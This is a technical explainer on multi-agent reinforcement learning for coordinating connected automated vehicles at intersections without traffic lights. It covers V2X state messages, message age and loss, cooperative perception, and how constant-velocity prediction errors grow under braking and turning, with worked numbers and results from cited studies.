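# Coordinating Vehicles at Intersections with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: What They Must Communicate, and When Constant-Velocity Prediction Is Enough

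## Intersections without traffic lights and the learned policies that drive through them

An unsignalised intersection is a road junction without traffic lights. Human drivers cross it by following right-of-way rules and stop signs and by watching each other. Connected and automated vehicles (CAVs) are self-driving vehicles that exchange radio messages with one another or with roadside equipment. Each can broadcast its position and velocity, and a control rule trained with machine learning can choose when it enters the intersection. Messages take time to arrive and some are lost, so each vehicle has to estimate where the others are now from slightly outdated information. The simplest way is to assume that they have kept the velocity they last reported. Whether this estimate is accurate enough to cross by depends on how old the message is and what the other vehicle has done since sending it.

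Intersections without traffic lights are dangerous with human drivers too. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites US road-safety agencies as reporting that 68% of intersection deaths in 2024 happened at intersections without signals.

A conflict zone is an area where two vehicles' paths cross or merge, and which the vehicles must not occupy at the same time. Where two roads cross at right angles, a northbound car and an eastbound car that are both going straight have a conflict zone a few metres wide. A car turning left has another with the oncoming traffic, and two cars turning into the same exit lane have one where they merge. A northbound car and a southbound car that are both going straight have none, so they can drive through the intersection at the same time.

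Each approaching vehicle must decide whether to go or yield, and the decision can depend on tenths of a second. Suppose car A is 40 m from a conflict zone and car B is 45 m from it, both travelling at 10 m/s, and each needs 0.9 s to pass through. A will occupy the zone from 4.0 to 4.9 s and B from 4.5 to 5.4 s. The overlap is the earlier exit minus the later entry, or 0.4 s, so one of the cars must delay its arrival by at least that much. If A's information about B is out of date and places B 49 m away, A computes an overlap of zero and detects no conflict.

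Yielding at every possible conflict makes crossing slow. *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a four-way intersection with 90 vehicles, half of them CAVs and half human-driven vehicles (HVs), which do not announce what they will do. When every CAV at the head of its lane went without yielding, 6.56% of vehicles collided and only 70.02% got across before the episode ended. A cautious rule that stopped the lower-priority vehicle whenever two arrival times were too close got every vehicle across, but the average crossing took 97 s. The learned controller cut that to 35 s and got 97.53% of vehicles across, with 0.10% in collisions.

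### With a manager or without

The older way to coordinate automated vehicles puts a computer, called the intersection manager, in charge of the junction. In Dresner and Stone's (2008) *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, each approaching vehicle requests a reservation for space and time in the intersection by sending the manager its arrival time, arrival speed, size and braking ability. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the vehicle's trip across it. If the vehicle would need a tile while another vehicle has it reserved, the manager rejects the request, and the vehicle slows down and sends another. Otherwise the manager confirms the reservation, on a first-come, first-served basis.

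In an early version of their simulator, with one lane in each direction and no turning, a manager with a two-by-two grid added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip, at a traffic level that overwhelmed every traffic light they tried. Even this scheme relied on a constant-velocity guess. Vehicles did not report their positions, so the manager estimated each vehicle's distance by multiplying its proposed arrival speed by the time left until arrival. It used this estimate to keep cars at the back of a queue from booking before the car in front.

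Under reservation-based control, a lost message delays vehicles but never causes a collision, because no vehicle enters the intersection without a confirmation. This safeguard is hard to get any other way. A vehicle that decides for itself from its neighbours' last reports lacks it, since there is no confirmation to wait for.

Central control requires a manager at every junction. VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Replacing the Stop Sign*, proposed unmanaged control, in which the vehicles coordinate their crossings among themselves. The book chapter *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that this peer-to-peer system keeps many of the benefits of the central one in low to moderate traffic, without special infrastructure.

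Learned controllers now come in both centralized and decentralized forms. In Yu and colleagues' system, a roadside unit, which is a fixed station with its own laser scanner, computes acceleration and steering for up to three CAVs and radios the commands to them. In Fan and colleagues' system, each CAV chooses its own actions using messages from other vehicles (V2V) and from a roadside unit that reports where the human-driven vehicles are. The term V2X covers both kinds of link. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026) combines the two approaches. A central network receives all positions and velocities and broadcasts only four numbers, which each vehicle combines with its own position and velocity to choose between speeding up and slowing down.

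### One decision step

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning as trial and error, in which an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the action worked. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several such agents together, which is harder because each vehicle's surroundings include other vehicles whose behaviour changes as they learn.

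In *V2V Cooperative Intersection Negotiation (Multi-Agent PPO)*, a small public project by Amiri, six vehicles approach a crossing on fixed paths. At each step, each vehicle observes 34 numbers. Six describe the vehicle itself, including its speed and its distance to the crossing. The other 28 fill four slots of seven numbers, one slot per neighbour, including the neighbour's relative distance, its speed and the time until it reaches the crossing. A small neural network maps these numbers to one of five actions: brake at 4 or 2 m/s², hold speed, or accelerate at 1.5 or 3 m/s². All the vehicles then move, and each gets a new observation.

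The network is the policy, the learned rule that turns a vehicle's observations into an action. All six vehicles run the same network with the same weights, so they behave differently only because they observe different things. Because they share weights, every vehicle's experience trains the same policy, which can also drive four vehicles or ten.

The policy of Fan and colleagues chooses only between Stop and Go, and only for the first vehicle in each lane. An ordinary car-following rule controls the other vehicles. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers the last 55 m before the stop line in about 4 s, so the policy, which decides every 0.1 s, can revise its choice about 40 times.

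The designer sets the trade-off between safety and delay through the reward. Lifshits and colleagues give a vehicle +50 for crossing, −300 for a collision and −5 for every other step, where a step lasts one second and an episode lasts at most 50 seconds. Waiting for a whole episode scores −250, which is still better than a collision. But these rewards can also favor taking a risk to save time. A vehicle that can cross now with collision probability *p* has an expected reward of 50 − 350*p*, while waiting four seconds and then crossing safely gives a reward of 30. Crossing now therefore has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below about 5.7%, which is a high risk to take to save four seconds. Their trained system had no collisions in 100 evaluation episodes, but that result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

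### The decision problem in symbols

Most of this literature states the task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each vehicle picks its own action, and "partially observable" that none sees the whole situation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Non-signalized Intersections*, define it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, r, {Ωᵢ}, O, γ⟩:

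| Symbol | General meaning | At an intersection |
|---|---|---|
| I | the decision-makers | the CAVs |
| S | the possible true states | positions and speeds of all vehicles present |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | Stop or Go, or a choice of accelerations |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that joint action a turns state s into s′ | how cars move, and what human drivers do |
| r | one reward for the whole team | progress, less penalties for waiting and collisions |
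| Ωᵢ | the possible observations of agent i | its own state and what it knows of the others |
| O | the probability of each observation | sensor range, late messages, lost messages |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | how much later rewards count |

A policy π(aᵢ | oᵢ) gives the probability of each action for a given observation. The aim is a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ].

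Under the strict definition, the whole team shares a single reward. The two 2026 papers use the name more loosely, since both also reward vehicles individually. The observation matters more for communication. For Fan and colleagues, it consists of the vehicle's own current state and the most recent valid record it has received of each other vehicle. The policy therefore acts on where the other vehicles were when they last got a message through, rather than where they are now.

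If a single decision-maker controls every vehicle, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Six vehicles with five possible accelerations each have 15,625 combinations at every step. The usual compromise is to train with shared information and act on local information. In an extreme version, Guo and colleagues train with the positions and speeds of all eight controlled CAVs, but each vehicle observes only its own when driving.

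Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the most common training method here. The current policy drives a batch of episodes, while a second network, the value function, estimates how much reward should follow from each situation. An action's advantage, Â, measures how much better things went than that estimate. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, in small steps. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

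min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, as in the work of Fan and colleagues, a good action brings no further gain once its probability has risen by a fifth, and so one lucky batch cannot overturn the policy. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, extended this to teams. Only training needs the value function, so it can take in global information that no agent has when it acts. They call that version multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), and the version in which the value function also sees only local observations independent PPO (IPPO).

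The global information made little difference in the StarCraft tests or in two-player games of Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards. In five-player Hanabi, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points, against 20.8 for the version without global information.

Papers on intersections do not always use these labels as defined. Fan and colleagues call their method MAPPO, but its value function reads only what the individual vehicle has received, so by the 2021 definition it is IPPO with pooled experience. Amiri uses IPPO and calls it that. Training with MAPPO also does not mean that each vehicle makes its own decisions on the road. The roadside unit described above runs policies trained with MAPPO and commands every CAV centrally.

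### What a state message holds, and how it ages

A state message is a short broadcast of a vehicle's position, speed, heading and time of measurement. In Europe the standards institute ETSI specifies one under the name "cooperative awareness message". A draft from ETSI (2013) lists these fields among others:

- the time at which the vehicle generated the message
- the type of sender
- a reference position
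- heading and speed
- whether the vehicle is driving forwards or backwards
- longitudinal acceleration
- lane number

ETSI is still revising the specification, most recently in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026). Volkswagen's connected cars in Europe already use the specification's messages, which Bauder (2023) studied in *Cooperative Awareness Messages*.

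The records in Fan and colleagues' simulation are similar, but they also include the vehicle's distance to the stop line, how long it has been waiting, and whether it will turn left or go straight. The receiver can't determine from these fields whether the sender is about to stop or go, so that requires a separate intention message.

Delay is the time such a message takes to reach the receiver, and packet loss is the share of messages that never arrive. Message age is the time since the newest received state of a neighbour was measured. Of the three, message age is the one that matters to the policy, because it reflects delay, packet loss and the time the received state waits for the next decision.

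Suppose car B drives at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) and measures and broadcasts its state every 100 ms. Car A also makes a decision every 100 ms. Messages take 120 ms to arrive, which is within the range of 30 to 180 ms that Fan and colleagues tested. B's first message, which contains its state at 0 ms, reaches A at 120 ms, and A first uses it at its next decision, at 200 ms. The message containing B's state at 200 ms is lost.

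| A decides at | A's newest record of B dates from | Message age | B has since driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 0 ms | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| 300 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| 400 ms | 100 ms | 300 ms | 4.2 m |
| 500 ms | 300 ms | 200 ms | 2.8 m |

A delay of 120 ms thus becomes an age of 200 ms even with no losses, and a single lost message adds another 100 ms, in which B travels 1.4 m. If each message is lost independently with probability *p*, the newest record is on average *p*/(1 − *p*) sending intervals older than it would be without losses. That is a ninth of an interval at 10% loss and one interval at 50%, the ends of the range that Fan and colleagues tried. At 50% loss, three messages in a row go missing one time in eight, and B travels a further 4.2 m in the meantime. Amiri's simulation also treats losses as independent, but Amiri points out that real radio channels tend to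 lose messages in bursts. Bursts make long gaps more common than calculated here.

Until a newer message arrives, A can keep using B's last reported position, or it can estimate B's current position from the last reported position and velocity and the age of the message. A third car, C, has its own radio link to B and may have missed a different message. A and C can then have different positions for B at the same instant and make different predictions about which car will reach the conflict zone first.

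## What shared state messages add to a vehicle's own sensors

An automated car's cameras, radar or lidar (a laser scanner) measure the position and speed of visible neighbours. A state message from another car can reveal that car when a building or a truck hides it from view. The message can also give the sender's own speed measurement, which may be more exact than an estimate from outside, and information that no sensor picks up, such as a planned turn. Most of the benefit that researchers have measured at intersections comes from revealing hidden road users.

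*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, notes that cooperative awareness messages mainly make others aware of the sender. Collective perception messages pass on the objects that the sender's sensors have detected, so they can also reveal a pedestrian or a car without a radio. Manoeuvre coordination messages carry plans.

### The same policy with and without radio

Amiri trained the six-vehicle policy under two conditions. In one, a car detects neighbours only within about 14 m, because the corners of the intersection block its view. In the other, it has the same sensors but also receives radio broadcasts, with a range of 70 m, that give each vehicle's distance to the conflict zone, its speed, the road it is on and a tie-breaking token. The network, reward, random seeds and amount of training were the same in both.

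Amiri trained three policies per condition, each with a different random seed and 12.9 million simulation steps, and tested them on 400 new episodes in which 10% of messages were lost. A collision ended an episode.

| | Sensors only | Sensors and radio |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 22.7 ± 9.6% | 4.7 ± 1.7% |
| Vehicles across, out of six | 5.07 | 5.79 |
| Mean speed | 4.30 m/s | 5.91 m/s |
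| Episode length | 75.1 steps | 54.9 steps |

The cars without radio drove more slowly and still collided almost five times as often.

Seeing only 14 m gives a car little warning at an intersection. Two cars that approach at right angles, equally far from the point where their paths cross, are 14 m apart when each is 9.9 m from that point. At the policy's maximum braking of 4 m/s², a car can stop within 9.9 m only if it is going slower than √(2 × 4 × 9.9) ≈ 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h. Stopping from 50 km/h takes 24 m. With a 70 m radio range, the same two cars can receive each other's messages 49 m from the crossing point, which is enough distance to stop from about 70 km/h. Slower cars can stop in time even with 14 m of sight, so the collision rate without radio also depends on how fast the trained policies drove.

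The radio can't have produced the gap by supplying better speeds for cars within range, because a car perceives those neighbours' states perfectly in both conditions. The token hardly mattered either. Amiri had included it because two cars with the same policy in mirror-image positions would otherwise both go or both stop. Changing a car's token from low to high, and nothing else, changed its action in only 1.2% of states. Exact mirror images almost never occur when distances and speeds vary continuously, so the cars rarely needed a tie-breaker.

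The crossing vehicle's arrival time had a much larger effect. The policy braked in 20% of states when that vehicle would reach the conflict zone within 4 s, and in none when it was far away. Amiri concludes that the benefit comes from perceiving the crossing vehicle sooner, and that a longer-range sensor would provide part of that benefit without a radio.

Amiri repeated the test on five fresh sets of episodes and got average collision rates of 23.7% without radio and 4.6% with it. The gap was about 13 times the variation between sets, which rules out the choice of test episodes as the explanation. Chance differences between training runs are a bigger concern, because the policies without radio varied a lot from seed to seed. With three training seeds, it is likely that the radio helped, but there is only a rough idea of how much.

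The policies with radio had trained at 10% message loss. Amiri then tested them at other loss rates:

| Messages lost | Episodes with a collision | Vehicles across, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 5.85 |
| 10% | 4.1% | 5.81 |
| 20% | 6.0% | 5.73 |
| 35% | 11.5% | 5.52 |
| 50% | 20.7% | 5.19 |
| 70% | 37.7% | 4.51 |
| 90% | 59.1% | 3.58 |

At 50% message loss, the advantage has almost gone. At 70%, these cars collide more often than cars that never had a radio, and at 90% they collide more than twice as often, although their sensors are just as good. This is probably because nearly all messages arrived during training, so the policy learned to treat a missing report as a sign that the road was empty. When messages stop arriving, it drives too fast for what its sensors can detect. Training with a wider range of loss rates might prevent this.

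Amiri also ran the policies with numbers of vehicles that they had never trained on:

| Vehicles | Episodes with a collision, sensors only | Episodes with a collision, with radio | Vehicles across, sensors only | Vehicles across, with radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.1% | 0.1% | 3.65 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 25.2% | 4.1% | 4.96 | 5.81 |
| 8 | 39.7% | 9.9% | 5.81 | 7.39 |
| 10 | 59.7% | 42.3% | 5.65 | 6.67 |

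The radio still prevents three quarters of the collisions with eight vehicles, but less than a third with ten. One possible cause is that each car has only four neighbour slots, so a car in a group of ten starts with no information about at least five of the others.

This is one developer's code release, and the simulation is simple. Cars follow fixed straight paths, messages arrive without delay, each message is lost independently of the others, and reported positions contain no errors. Amiri also points out that 14 m of sight is realistic at a built-up corner but understates how far modern sensors can see at an open one.

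*Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also finds a benefit from communication. A safety filter that overrides dangerous actions intervened 11.4% of the time with communication and 18.7% without.

How much messages help depends heavily on how much the cars can see without them. In Traffic Junction, a toy grid task for testing learned communication, *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) reports that 30% of episodes were crash-free without messages and 97% with them. But the cars in that task observe only their own position and how many cars share it. *AC2C* (2023) likewise sets the cars' vision range to zero to emphasise the effect of communication. Such results show how much messages help cars that, unlike real ones, can see almost nothing.

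### Crossing without messages

If messages mainly add what a car's own sensors miss, a car that can already see the whole intersection should be able to cross without them. Cederle, Fabris and Susto trained cars to do this in *A Distributed Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Each car receives a 48 × 48 pixel overhead image of its surroundings, centred on itself. It uses the last three images, taken 0.1 s apart, to choose between target speeds of 0 and 15 m/s. Each car uses one of three trained networks, depending on whether its route turns left, turns right or goes straight.

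The method needs no messages and no central server. Cars aren't told where the others intend to turn, so they have to react to how the others move. In simulation, with 600 vehicles an hour, the cars had shorter travel and waiting times than under any of five traffic-light settings. But some cars collided, whereas none did under the traffic lights. Two of the ten training runs produced policies with no collisions, and Cederle and colleagues suggest using one of those. A policy chosen because it had no collisions in one set of test scenarios could still cause them in others, so it would need testing on new ones.

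The images come from a simulator, and the paper describes no buildings or parked trucks that would block the view. On a real car, they would come from a surround-view system, which combines the car's own sensors into one picture but cannot see around corners. The result therefore shows that cars can coordinate without messages when the view is open, but not what happens at a blind intersection. The paper also does not compare this method with a version that uses messages.

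A car can deal with a blind corner by assuming another car might be hidden there. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) simulated a left turn across two lanes with right of way, where a stopped vehicle blocked the view. A planner that allowed for possible hidden cars approached cautiously and arrived 3.8 s later than one with a full view. A planner that didn't allow for hidden cars slowed down but didn't stop, and ran a greater risk.

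For a cautious car, messages do more to save time than to prevent collisions. In *Share the Unseen* (Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), vehicles tell each other which areas they have observed. A car that knows an area is empty can drive less cautiously and still avoid collisions.

### Hidden road users that send nothing

A state message describes only its sender, so it can't help with a hidden car that has no radio. *An End-to-End Collaborative Learning Approach for Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Occluded Scenarios* (Parada, Tian and colleagues, 2024) studies this case in simulation. Two CAVs drove among other vehicles that sent nothing, at an intersection hidden by tall trees and on a road with a blind summit. Each CAV used a small neural network to reduce its lidar scan to a grid of features, which it sent to the other CAV. The CAVs learned their policies with MAPPO.

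To see how much sharing helped, they compared it with policies that used only their own lidar, shared the raw scans, or received the true position of every vehicle:

| What each CAV knows | Collision rate, intersection | Collision rate, blind summit |
|---|---|---|
| Its own lidar only | 10.43% | 12.15% |
| Shared raw scans | 5.12% | 4.24% |
| Shared lidar features | 2.12% | 3.07% |
| True positions of all vehicles | 4.87% | 1.91% |

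The last row comes closest to testing the occlusion argument directly. Knowing only the positions of the hidden vehicles prevented about half of the collisions at the intersection and five sixths of those at the summit. Every method's results varied by several percentage points between test runs, so the order of the bottom three rows means little.

Sharing features takes far less radio capacity than sharing scans. The features form a 4 × 128 × 128 grid, or 65,536 numbers, sent 20 times a second. At 32 bits per number, that is about 42 megabits per second (Mbps), which compression by a factor of 40 reduces to about 1 Mbps. Parada and colleagues report 1.075 Mbps, against about 80 Mbps for the raw scans. They put the capacity of DSRC, a short-range radio standard for vehicles, at 2.0 Mbps, and that of C-V2X, its cellular alternative, at 7.2 Mbps. But nearby cars share a radio channel, so their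 two CAVs together would need 2.15 Mbps, slightly more than DSRC provides.

The policy also depended on good lidar data. It still worked with 20% of the lidar points missing, but its collision rate rose about fivefold as the missing share increased from 20% to 30%, and it did worse than the policy that shared nothing.

A list of detected objects is much smaller still. *CooperDrive* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such lists on two real cars at intersections with blocked views. One car sent its own position and the objects it had detected, and the other added them to its own detections. With the messages and the same planning software, the shortest predicted time to a collision rose from 2.05 to 6.62 s, and the share of planning steps that broke a safety limit fell from 18% to 2%. The messages used 0.09 Mbps, so about 22 such senders would fit into 2 Mbps. The process from sensing to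 planning took 89 ms on average.

According to Qu and colleagues, sharing features takes over 660 Mbps, hundreds of times the figure from Parada and colleagues. The methods Qu and colleagues cite send much larger sets of features, while Parada and colleagues designed their feature sets to be small and then compressed them.

Pedestrians are a harder case because they usually don't carry transmitters that send signals cars can receive. *CoSel* (2026) uses shared detections to choose among the paths that a car's planner proposes. One simulated test removed all pedestrians from the car's own sensor data in 72 scenarios. The planner alone had collisions in 50 of them. With shared detections, it had collisions in 19, barely more than the 17 when the car's sensors worked normally.

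The detections can also come from a roadside unit. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, tested this on a university campus with one real car and one simulated one. The unit controlled both cars through the intersection. The real car stopped 8.5 m from pedestrians, compared with 3.2 m in a drive without coordinated control, so the difference can't be attributed to better detection alone.

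These gains depend on how many vehicles have radios. A state message helps only if both the hidden car and the car that needs to know about it have one. If a fraction *p* of cars have radios, distributed at random, then both cars have one in *p*² of all pairs. That is 25% of pairs when half the cars have radios, and 81% when 90% do.

Recorded traffic shows a similar pattern. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replayed real traffic and let randomly chosen vehicles share everything they could see, without delay. It measured risk by adding up the danger over the time one road user could not see another, and looked at the worst tenth of cases. For vehicles at an intersection in Chongqing, 72% of the original risk remained with half of the vehicles connected, 43% with three quarters and 25% with nine tenths. At a busier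 intersection in Changchun, 42% remained with nine tenths connected.

At a merging lane, about a quarter of the risk remained even when every vehicle was connected, because some vehicles were out of view of all the others. State messages would help there, since a car can report its own position when no other vehicle can see it.

### More exact speeds, and plans

None of these experiments varied speed accuracy alone, but a short calculation estimates its effect on predicted arrival times. A car at distance *d* and speed *v* arrives after *d*/*v* seconds, so a speed error of δ shifts its predicted arrival by about *d*δ/*v*². For a car 45 m away at 10 m/s, an error of 0.5 m/s shifts the arrival by 0.23 s, which could hide a narrow conflict. At 10 m, the same error shifts it by only 0.05 s. The error therefore matters most when the car is far away, when there is usually still time to correct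 it with newer measurements.

Rough speed estimates can be enough in practice. In Cederle and colleagues' study, each car could infer the other cars' speeds only from how far they had moved across three small images, and most cars still crossed safely.

A reported position can also be less exact than one from a sensor, because it depends on how accurately the sender measures its own location. Qu and colleagues added errors to the satellite positions in recorded drives. At the mildest setting, positions were off by 2.26 m on average, the distance a car covers in 0.23 s at 10 m/s. Matching lidar scans to a map reduced the error to 0.52 m.

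Better sensors would not reveal another vehicle's plans. A slight slowdown can signal that a car is going to yield, as the *MAEAD* survey notes, but only once the slowdown has begun. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) simulated motorway lane changes in which a car asked a neighbour to slow down and make room. When cars shared their plans instead of predicting each other's movements by assuming constant speed, the success rate rose from 57% to 85% in lighter traffic and from 41% to 79% in denser traffic. A lane change failed if it took too long or the car abandoned it. Predictions that assumed constant acceleration gave similar results to those that assumed constant speed.

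This probably overstates the value of sharing plans. The simulation computed the "shared" plans with the same model that moved the vehicles, so they were almost perfectly accurate. Cars with access to these plans also took account of all vehicles up to 500 m ahead, while the others considered only their nearest neighbours. A lane change also requires looking up to 5 s ahead, and other drivers have far more time to change speed in that period than in the few tenths of a second by which a state message is typically out of date. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues report that ETSI has nevertheless decided to let the newest version of its awareness message include the sender's planned path about once a second.

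## Constant-velocity prediction and how its error grows

Suppose car B's newest message is τ seconds old and gives its position p and velocity v. Constant-velocity prediction places B at

p̂ = p + vτ.

Velocity has a direction, so in the plane the estimate has two parts. *Maritime Vessel Tracking* (2025), which applies the same model to ships, writes them in terms of speed v and heading ψ:

x̂ = x + v cos ψ · τ,  ŷ = y + v sin ψ · τ.

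When B's path is known, its position can be described by one number, the distance s it has driven along the path. The estimate is then ŝ = s + vτ. This suits a simulation like Amiri's, where each car controls only its speed along a fixed route.

In the earlier example, car A missed a conflict because it placed B 49 m away instead of 45 m. A was holding the last state, which means it treated B's last reported position as current, even though the message was 0.4 s old and B was moving at 10 m/s. Moving B forward by 10 × 0.4 = 4 m corrects its distance to 45 m, and A detects the conflict.

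The receiver calculates τ from the measurement time in the message, so the two cars' clocks have to agree. At 10 m/s, a 50 ms difference between the clocks shifts the position estimate by 0.5 m.

### When the neighbour brakes or speeds up

A car with initial speed v and steady acceleration a, which is negative when braking, travels vτ + ½aτ² in τ seconds. If the receiver keeps using the last reported position, its error is this whole distance, or roughly vτ when the message is recent. *Experimental Analysis of Safety Application Reliability in V2V Networks* (2020) defines tracking error this way, as the distance between a vehicle's true position and the last one received. Constant-velocity prediction accounts for the vτ and leaves an error of ½aτ².

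Suppose B is driving at 10 m/s and starts to brake at 4 m/s² at the moment it measures its state:

| Message age | B has driven (error of holding) | Predicted at constant velocity | Error of constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.98 m | 1 m | 0.02 m |
| 0.5 s | 4.5 m | 5 m | 0.5 m |
| 1 s | 8 m | 10 m | 2 m |
| 2 s | 12 m | 20 m | 8 m |
| 2.5 s | 12.5 m | 25 m | 12.5 m |
| 3 s | 12.5 m | 30 m | 17.5 m |

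US safety messages go out up to 10 times per second, according to the *v2v communications factsheet* from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, so the first row is about the best a receiver can expect. In the earlier example of late and lost messages, the data was 0.2 to 0.3 s old. At those ages, constant-velocity prediction is off by 0.08 to 0.18 m, while holding the last reported position is off by 1.9 to 2.8 m.

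Doubling the message age roughly doubles the error from holding the last reported position, but it quadruples the error from assuming constant velocity. The two errors are equal when vτ − ½aτ² = ½aτ², where a is now the magnitude of the deceleration. This gives τ = v/a, the time at which the car stops, which is 2.5 s here. After that, the held position stays 12.5 m off, while the constant-velocity error grows by 10 m every second. For a car moving at 2 m/s, the errors are equal after only 0.5 s, but both are then just 0.5 m.

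If B speeds up instead, constant velocity is more accurate than holding at every age, unless B is pulling away from a standstill. In that case its last reported speed is zero, so both methods leave it at the stop line and underestimate its travel by ½aτ², or 1.5 m after one second at 3 m/s².

Holding a moving car's last known position always places it too far back. Constant-velocity prediction places a car too far forward if it is braking and too far back if it is accelerating.

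Real drivers do not brake steadily from the instant of a measurement. If the acceleration at time u after the measurement is a(u), the error of constant velocity is

∫₀^τ (τ − u) a(u) du,

so acceleration early in the gap counts for more than acceleration late in it. If B begins braking half a second after its last measurement, the error at an age of 1 s is 0.5 m instead of 2 m. The table therefore shows the worst moment to start braking at 4 m/s².

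According to *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018), a vehicle's velocity can be treated as nearly constant if its changes between measurements are small compared with the velocity itself, or aτ ≪ v in the symbols used here. For the braking car, aτ is 4% of v when τ is 0.1 s and 40% when τ is 1 s.

An error in the reported speed adds to the error from braking. If the speed is off by σ, the position estimate drifts by στ at message age τ, even when the car holds a constant speed. With σ = 0.5 m/s, the drift is 0.05 m at an age of 0.1 s, which is more than braking adds. The two errors are equal at τ = 2σ/a = 0.25 s, and at greater ages hard braking adds more. An error in the reported position stays the same size as the message ages.

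### When the neighbour turns

A car can change its velocity without changing its speed. *Learning Vehicle Trajectory Uncertainty* (2022) uses the example of a vehicle driving in a circle. Its velocity always points along the tangent, so a constant-velocity model predicts that it will leave the circle in a straight line.

Suppose a car takes a left turn with a radius of 12 m at 6 m/s. Its heading changes by 6/12 = 0.5 radians, or about 29°, per second. After 1 s the car is 5.75 m forward and 1.47 m to the left of where it started. Constant-velocity prediction puts it 6 m straight ahead, an error of 1.5 m. After 2 s the error is 5.8 m, and the predicted position may be in another lane or on the far side of the junction.

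These errors follow the same rule as braking errors. A car on a curve of radius R accelerates sideways at v²/R, here 3 m/s², so the error is about ½ × 3 × τ², which gives 1.5 m after 1 s and 6 m after 2 s. (The 6 m figure is slightly too high because the sideways acceleration changes direction as the car turns.) At a message age of 0.3 s, the error is only 0.14 m. *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (2026) likewise describes constant velocity as a solid baseline for up to about a second, but says it diverges on curved paths.

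Predicting along the lane removes this error. The receiver moves the car forward by vτ along the centre line of its lane, around the bend, and looks up that point on the map. For the turning car above, which keeps its speed at 6 m/s, the prediction is exact after 1 s and 2 s. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) uses a similar baseline, with constant speed and a heading taken from the nearest lane centre lines.

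If a car slows down in the bend, the prediction is still off by ½aτ², now measured along the lane. The receiver also has to know which lane the car will follow. Where one lane leads both straight on and left, choosing the wrong branch causes an error as large as the one the method was meant to remove. In the simulation by Fan and colleagues, messages include the planned turn, so the receiver knows which branch to use. Without that field, the receiver can narrow down the route from the lane the car is in, or wait until the car starts to turn.

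### From position to arrival time

At constant velocity, the time until B reaches the conflict zone is its remaining distance divided by its speed. If the last message put B at distance d, that is

T = (d − vτ)/v = d/v − τ.

With constant-velocity prediction, B's estimated time to arrival counts down in real time as the message ages, so the predicted moment of arrival stays fixed until a new message corrects it. If the receiver instead holds the last reported state, the estimate stays at d/v, and once the message is τ seconds old, the predicted arrival is τ seconds too late.

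Predicting when B will arrive depends much more on the constant-velocity assumption than estimating where B is now. The position estimate assumes that B has kept its speed for the few tenths of a second since its last message, while the arrival prediction assumes that B will keep that speed all the way to the conflict zone. Even if B has only just sent a message, it may still change speed before it gets there.

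Take a car 20 m from the zone at 10 m/s, which is due in 2 s. Solving d = vT + ½aT² for T gives its actual arrival if it changes speed steadily from now on:

| What the car does | It arrives after |
|---|---|
| speeds up at 2 m/s² | 1.71 s |
| keeps its speed | 2.00 s |
| brakes at 1 m/s² | 2.25 s |
| brakes at 2 m/s² | 2.76 s |
| brakes at 2.5 m/s² | 4.00 s, just as it stops |
| brakes at 4 m/s² | never |

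In the last row, the car stops after v²/2a = 12.5 m, which is 7.5 m short of the zone. The car never reaches the zone at any braking rate above v²/2d = 2.5 m/s², which is much gentler than an emergency stop. Near that rate, a small difference in braking changes the arrival time by a second or more.

When a car leaves the zone also matters. *PRISA* (Bang, Abubakr and colleagues, 2026), a roadside system that monitors intersections with lidar, calculates the safety gap between two crossing road users from their predicted paths. The gap is the time between the first leaving the shared area and the second entering it, and it is zero if both are predicted to be there at the same time.

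A car that needs 9 m to get through the zone would leave it after 2.9 s at a constant 10 m/s. If it keeps braking at 2 m/s², it enters at 2.76 s and stops 5 m inside. A vehicle that had planned to pass just behind the car would find the zone blocked. A vehicle waiting for the car to go first is merely delayed when the car stops short.

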